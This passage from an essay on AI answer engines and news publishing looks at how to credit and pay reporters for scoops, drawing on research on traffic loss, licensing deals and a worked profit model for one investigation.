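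The Tow Center researchers saw a milder version of this. Perplexity's paid service cited copies on other sites for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts they tested, although the *Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity.

An engine could instead credit the earliest page, which would usually favour the newspaper over the site that copied it two minutes later. But the newspaper would have asked the council for comment the day before, and a council hoping to limit criticism might publish its own statement first, at 8:40. The engine would then credit the discovery to the city that had hidden the tests.

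Counting mentions would be better. If 20 of the 60 pages say that the newspaper broke the story, an engine that read them all could work out whom to name. Google has used signals of this kind. It said in 2019 that it had changed its search rankings to favour original reporting, and in 2022 it began putting a "highly cited" label on stories that many other publishers link to. The approach relies on other reporters following the norm against plagiarism, and it fails in the first few minutes, before anyone has mentioned the newspaper.

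It also assumes that a single party found the fact. Laboratory staff measured the lead, and a city employee may have leaked the spreadsheet. The newspaper established that officials had hidden the results, and a rival might confirm the count from the city's records the next day. Professional custom would credit the newspaper for exposing the concealment, but an engine that had to credit everyone who contributed to the number 212 would face the difficulty Scalia described of tracing every contributor to a work.

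The magazine's ranking is easier to credit than the firm's table. "Best" is a judgment, and a shopper has reason to ask whose, so an engine that names the winner benefits from naming the magazine. But an engine that cites the manufacturer's sheet for a bearing's diameter has already cited the original source. The firm's contribution is visible only where it corrected a misprint and the engine's figure matches the table instead of the sheet. The firm could create such evidence by planting false entries, as Rural did with invented subscribers, but a mechanic might then fit the wrong bearing.

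## How each rule changes what developers and gatherers do

An AI company that can satisfy a legal rule by rewording an answer or naming its source will usually do that instead of paying. How badly this hurts gatherers depends on how much they lose to copying. Economists measured copying among news sites before AI systems began answering questions about the news.

### Copying before answer engines

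*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) covers everything the main French news media put online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents. The researchers' software sorted the documents into 25,000 stories, found the outlet that published each one first, and searched later articles for passages copied word for word. A story took 169 minutes on average to reach the readers of another outlet, but less than four minutes in a quarter of cases. So in the scoop case, the newspaper's lead over the answer engine is no shorter than the lead many newspapers already had over one another.

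Only about a third of the text was original. Much of the rest came from news agencies, whose subscribers may reprint their reports. But outlets also copied from competitors, and only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied. The software could not detect paraphrase, so the true amount of copying was higher.

Outlets still gained readers from original reporting. Cagé and colleagues compared articles about the same event and estimated from social media shares that an article with 50 percentage points more original text had about 45% more readers. Original text drew between 45% and 61% of all reading, although it made up a third of what the outlets published. Their preferred explanation is that readers look at several sites and favour the one with the fullest account. Copies were poor substitutes because a site that copied an article typically reproduced less than a tenth of it.

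An answer engine weakens that protection. A reader who finds a thin copy of the lead-test story has to visit the newspaper for the rest, but someone using an answer engine can ask when the officials began hiding results. The French findings are reassuring about copying by rival newspapers but provide little evidence about copying by a system that can also answer follow-up questions.

### Readers lost to AI answers

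The best measurement of lost readers comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places on its results pages, usually above the links. The two economists paid 1,065 American adults to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third went to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search.

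Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches and cut clicks to outside websites on those searches from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, according to Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 7% of the remaining clicks, or roughly one click for every 40 searches. Removing the overviews did not change how participants rated their searches. People stayed no longer on a website when they reached it from a link inside an overview or below one. This contradicts Google's argument that AI sends publishers fewer but better visits.

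The participants were volunteers using desktop computers, and the experiment counted clicks to every kind of website, not just news. The loss across all searches was also smaller than 40%, because most searches showed no overview. If those searches produced about as many clicks as the others, overviews removed about 16% of all clicks.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a smaller effect on Wikipedia. It compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google did not yet show overviews by default. After the American launch in May 2024, English visits fell by about 5% relative to the others, or about 100 million visits a month. The drop on searches that showed an overview must have been larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers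 are in the United States and Google was showing overviews on only some searches.

Publishers report larger losses. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, notes that DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. That figure is a worst case from a company seeking regulation, so it is weak evidence of the usual loss. A survey cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google referrals to premium publishers fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025.

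However, some evidence suggests that AI features can bring websites traffic. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a website that opted out of those features to see how much traffic they brought, though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks as a result. Earlier news aggregators also helped publishers, but their readers had to click through to learn much. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain.

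Chatbots send publishers very few readers. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* cites figures from the licensing platform TollBit showing that people clicked through from AI tools to a publisher's site 0.8% of the time in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.27% of the time in the fourth. Sites with licensing deals had a higher rate, but it fell faster, from 8.8% at the start of the year to 1.33% at the end, so a licence may bring in money but evidently does not keep readers coming.

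### What AI companies pay for

The largest known deals are worth about $50 million a year. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year, $250 million contract with OpenAI in 2024 (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). It has since made a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026). Most publishers could not get nearly as much. OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups may be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, 2026).

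Early contracts were mostly for training text. Rob Kelly, who runs a podcast about media and AI and has logged 99 deals, told The Media Copilot that nearly all the deals announced in 2024 included training. It is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals, as developers pay more for material to use when someone asks a question. TollBit counted about 15% fewer visits by training crawlers between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, and about 33% more by programs that fetch pages for answers.

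AI companies sometimes pay for material that copyright hardly protects. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that The New York Times licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025, along with its cooking app and sports site, although American copyright gives almost no protection to a list of ingredients. The clearest example is Anthropic's first deal with a news publisher, which Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026) describes as a change of course after years of relying on fair use. AP supplied live results on the night of the November 2026 midterm elections for Claude to display with credit, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Adweek report. Neither Anthropic nor AP disclosed the price.

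Anthropic paid to get fresh vote counts from a reliable source when its users wanted them, not for permission to repeat the counts, which nobody owns. According to the Chinese summary, some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to get it to negotiate, and this had left Claude weak on current events. The firm with the spare-part table could sell access in the same way, since a developer that wants 60,000 checked dimensions quickly may find it cheaper to buy them than to read the manufacturers' sheets.

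Legal threats also lead to deals. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, and CNN has signed with Google while it sues Perplexity. A publisher with a doubtful claim can therefore still get paid if it can afford to sue.

How a contract sets the fee matters as much as the amount. An executive of People Inc., a magazine publisher, calls its Meta contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Suppose the newspaper sold 10,000 stories a year to an AI company for a flat $500,000. The fee would pay for three investigations like the one into the lead tests. But the lead-test story would earn $50, the same as a rewritten press release, so the fee would give the editor no reason to commission another investigation.

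Yahoo has agreed to a different model with the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly Really Simple Licensing. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays one fee, tied to revenue, for content from all the members. A Nieman Lab item of the same title (Deck, 2026) relays that payouts depend partly on how the product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, and that using an article only to check a fact may earn less. Even a system designed by publishers may therefore pay least for the facts, the part of a scoop that costs most to produce.

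### One scoop in dollars

The newspaper spent $150,000 on the lead-test story. Suppose 500,000 people would read it if no AI system repeated the finding, and that each is worth 40 cents in advertising and new subscriptions. The story then earns $200,000, a profit of $50,000. The general formula is:

profit = readers × value per reader × (1 − share diverted) − cost

If AI answers divert 30% of the readers, revenue falls to $140,000 and the newspaper loses $10,000. It breaks even if they divert 25%.

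Suppose a court makes AI companies wait a day before repeating the finding, and 60% of the readers come on that day. The newspaper keeps all $120,000 from those 300,000 people. AI answers still divert 30% of the other 200,000 readers, so that group brings in $56,000 instead of $80,000. The newspaper's total revenue is $176,000, and its profit after $150,000 in costs is $26,000.

Without a delay, the newspaper would need $10,000 from the AI company to break even, or about 6.7 cents for each of the 150,000 readers it lost. If the company earns 5 cents from each answer and gives one answer to each of those readers, it takes in only $7,500, so it will drop the story from its answers instead of paying.

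The results depend heavily on the assumptions, as this table shows.

| What changes | Profit with no rule | Profit with a one-day delay | Fee per lost reader needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$10,000 | $26,000 | 6.7 cents |
| Answers divert 10% | $30,000 | $42,000 | None |
| Answers divert 50% | −$50,000 | $10,000 | 20 cents |
| Only 10% of readers come on the first day | −$10,000 | −$4,000 | 6.7 cents |
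| Each reader is worth 35 cents | −$27,500 | $4,000 | 18.3 cents |

A 30% diversion rate is higher than the experiment on AI Overviews would suggest for early 2026. If 60% of the newspaper's readers came through Google and overviews removed 16% of those visits, the newspaper would lose about 10% of its readers and still make $30,000 on the story. If an overview appeared on every search, it would lose about 24%, almost exactly the break-even rate. Chatbots and AI Mode would add to these losses.

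A delay much shorter than a day can be enough for the newspaper to break even. With 30% diversion, the delay has to cover only the first sixth of its readers, about 83,000 people. If that many come in the first three hours, a three-hour delay is enough. Rival outlets in the French data took nearly that long on average to carry a story, so a newspaper whose scoop spreads slowly might get the time it needs just by keeping AI companies off its own page. That would not work in the quarter of cases where a copy appeared within four minutes.

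The fee depends most on how many answers it takes to lose one reader. In the experiment, overviews removed about one click for every four searches that showed an overview. At that ratio, the 150,000 lost readers correspond to 600,000 answers, because most people who asked would not have opened the article anyway. The AI company earns $30,000 at 5 cents an answer, so it could cover the newspaper's $10,000 loss with a fee of about 1.7 cents an answer and still make money.

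But a newspaper with the right to refuse would not accept 1.7 cents. Each answer costs it a quarter of the 40 cents a reader is worth, or 10 cents, which is twice what the AI company earns. The newspaper therefore refuses, and the company drops the story. A royalty fixed by law anywhere between 1.7 and 5 cents would keep the story in the answers and cover the cost of reporting it. This is a good argument for payment without control, which Jane Ginsburg proposed for works of information in 1990. But whoever set the rate would need to know all these numbers, which differ for every story.

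The model also leaves out reasons to investigate other than the money a single story makes. A newspaper may print a story at a loss to keep subscribers loyal or because the editor thinks the city should know about it. If the investigation had cost $250,000, it would have lost $50,000 before any AI system repeated its findings.

### The cheapest way to comply

Copyright in the answers themselves is the easiest rule for developers to satisfy. Rewriting takes people time, which may be one reason Comline's translators followed Nikkei's articles sentence by sentence. A language model can reorder the facts and state them in plain sentences at almost no extra cost. The rewritten answer is lawful, but the reader learns as much from it as before, so the newspaper still loses $10,000.

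If developers need a licence to train on protected text, they can avoid paying the newspaper in several ways. They can license a few large archives and leave out small publishers. They can train on retellings. In the experiment by Lee, Huang and colleagues, retellings taught a model the content of documents at least as well as the originals did. Developers can also do the copying in Japan, which has no opt-out. The EU has tried to block this last option. The preamble to its AI Act says that companies offering models in Europe must respect opt-outs wherever the training took place. This would be difficult to enforce when a publisher can't tell what a developer copied.

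A rule against fetching pages without permission would protect the scoop more in its first few minutes. An AI company could respond by paying for access, waiting for the site that rewrites the story at 9:02, or buying the page from a scraping service. TollBit (2026) reports that such services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or about 2 cents each. One fetched page could supply all 600,000 answers, while a royalty of about 1.7 cents per answer would cost $10,000. Unless the law makes scraping much riskier, few companies would choose the licence on price.

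AI bots often ignore requests in robots.txt. They did so on 30% of visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 13% that spring, according to TollBit figures reported in Digiday. The figure was 42% for OpenAI's program that fetches pages during a chat.

Under the hot-news claim, an AI company can either wait or credit the source. Waiting would make its answers stale and be worth $36,000 to the newspaper, turning a $10,000 loss into a $26,000 gain. Crediting costs the company nothing, so a well-advised company will choose it, but it brings the newspaper far less. In the experiment, the links in AI Overviews produced about a tenth as many clicks as the overviews removed. If credit brought back one lost reader in ten, the newspaper would recover $6,000 and still lose $4,000.

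The European database right depends on how much a company takes, so it leads to different behaviour. An engine could fetch only the rows that mechanics ask for, keep no copy, and use the manufacturers' sheets when they are easy to find. The firm would then have a claim mainly for the rare parts, which probably cost it the most to check. Under a bargaining law like Canada's, a company can stop carrying news, as Meta did, or leave out the links.

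### One citation, several legal effects

Naming a source helps an AI company under some of these rules but not others. Suppose the engine tells a resident, "The city hid 212 failed lead tests, according to the newspaper," and links to the story. The credit nearly defeats a hot-news claim, but if the rest of the answer copied the newspaper's sentences, it would still infringe copyright, as Comline's abstracts did.

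The citation also helps the newspaper prove copying, because a link beside the answer is close to an admission that the engine used its story. The lawyer James Rubinowitz told Bloomberg Government that Perplexity had probably "shot itself in the foot" by making its sources so easy to trace. A model that answers from its training data leaves no such evidence, so its developer faces less legal risk by giving less credit.

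A false statement credited to the newspaper may also bring a trademark claim, which an uncredited one would not. In the collective that Yahoo joined, credit also affects a publisher's share of the pool. If an operator paid a fee for each citation, it could save money by having its engine cite three of the ten pages it read instead of six.

An operator worried mainly about hot-news claims therefore has reason to cite every source, while one worried mainly about copyright suits or citation fees has reason to cite as few as users will tolerate. Users want to check the answers, which is probably the main reason engines cite sources. A payment scheme could avoid punishing companies that give credit by charging for the pages an engine retrieves, whether or not it names them. The operator would have to log those pages and let an auditor inspect the log.

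### How gatherers respond

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that, starting in mid-2023, about 75% of top news publishers asked AI companies not to crawl their sites. In the six weeks after a large publisher did so, its weekly visits fell about 7% compared with publishers that had not. A panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain drop, so the lost visits were probably not all from bots.

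Zhao and Berman think the most likely cause is that chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. That seems a large effect to attribute to chatbots, which sent little traffic before the data end in May 2024. Publishers may also have blocked sooner when they expected their traffic to fall. Even so, blocking did not bring readers back, and some publishers stopped blocking in 2024.

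Blocking also does little for a publisher that acts alone. In an article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen point out that people click less because an answer is on the page, whoever supplied the facts in it. If the newspaper opts out, Google can still write an overview from the television station's report, and the newspaper loses readers anyway. Radsch notes that in September 2025 the judge in the American search-monopoly case against Google refused to order such an opt-out because he had heard from no publisher about the harm. The experiment now provides evidence of the harm, but it also suggests that an opt-out would not have prevented it.

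Publishers also changed what they make. Between late 2022 and May 2024, the large newspapers in Zhao and Berman's data added interactive features and images much faster than text, which makes sense if a chatbot can summarise an article more easily than a map. The newspapers did not cut editorial hiring relative to other jobs, which is some evidence against the fear that copying quickly destroys reporting, although the data cover large publishers before Google introduced AI Overviews. *Business Insider* later cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell 55% in three years, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but part of that fall came before the overviews.

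The newspaper might respond by publishing an interactive map of the failed tests, so that residents have to visit its site to find their street. The magazine has a better opportunity because AI companies want to sell things. A consultant told Davies that product journalism could support Meta's shopping features, and Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button for requesting a quote inside the answer. The magazine could license its ranking for a share of each air purifier sale. It would then depend on sales of the products it judges, and readers might reasonably trust its ranking less.

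### What stronger rights would cost

The most obvious harm is that fewer people would learn the facts. In the version of the model with 600,000 answers, 450,000 went to people who would not have opened the newspaper's story. If the newspaper refuses permission and the engine drops the story, those people may not find out that the city hid failed lead tests. If the engine has to wait a day and 60% of them ask on the first day, 270,000 have to wait too. The newspaper gains $36,000 from that delay, or about 13 cents for each person who waits. That gain might justify delaying news of a football transfer, but few people would accept it as a reason to delay a warning about drinking water.

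Stronger rights would also favour companies that can afford to pay. A start-up with $10 million in revenue cannot sign a contract for $50 million a year. The economist Christian Peukert argues in ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) that private deals will leave fewer large publishers selling content and fewer large AI companies buying it. This concentration has begun to appear among publishers. According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers fare worst, because they lack the lawyers of the big ones and are less satisfied than the small ones with just being discovered. Regional newspapers probably belong in that group.

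A fee tied to revenue reduces this problem. At a rate of 5%, the start-up would pay $500,000 and a company earning $10 billion would pay $500 million. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective that Yahoo joined, told Guaglione that his approach is meant to let new companies in. The law professor Kristelia García goes further in ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, proposing compulsory licences so that smaller AI firms can get the same material as large ones. Publishers would lose the power to refuse, which is what takes the story out of the answers in the model.

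A right that belongs to whoever found a fact first would also lead to disputes over who that was. The French researchers' software identified the first outlet to publish each of 25,000 stories, so timestamps could settle many cases cheaply, but not one in which a rival had been investigating the same water department for months and published at 9:10. The rival would have to prove that it had found the 212 tests itself, perhaps by revealing notes that could expose a source. The newspaper would be suing over a delay worth $36,000, and a contested federal lawsuit could easily cost more than that. Large publishers could afford to sue anyway, and a small outlet that had done its own reporting might hold its story for a day to avoid a claim.
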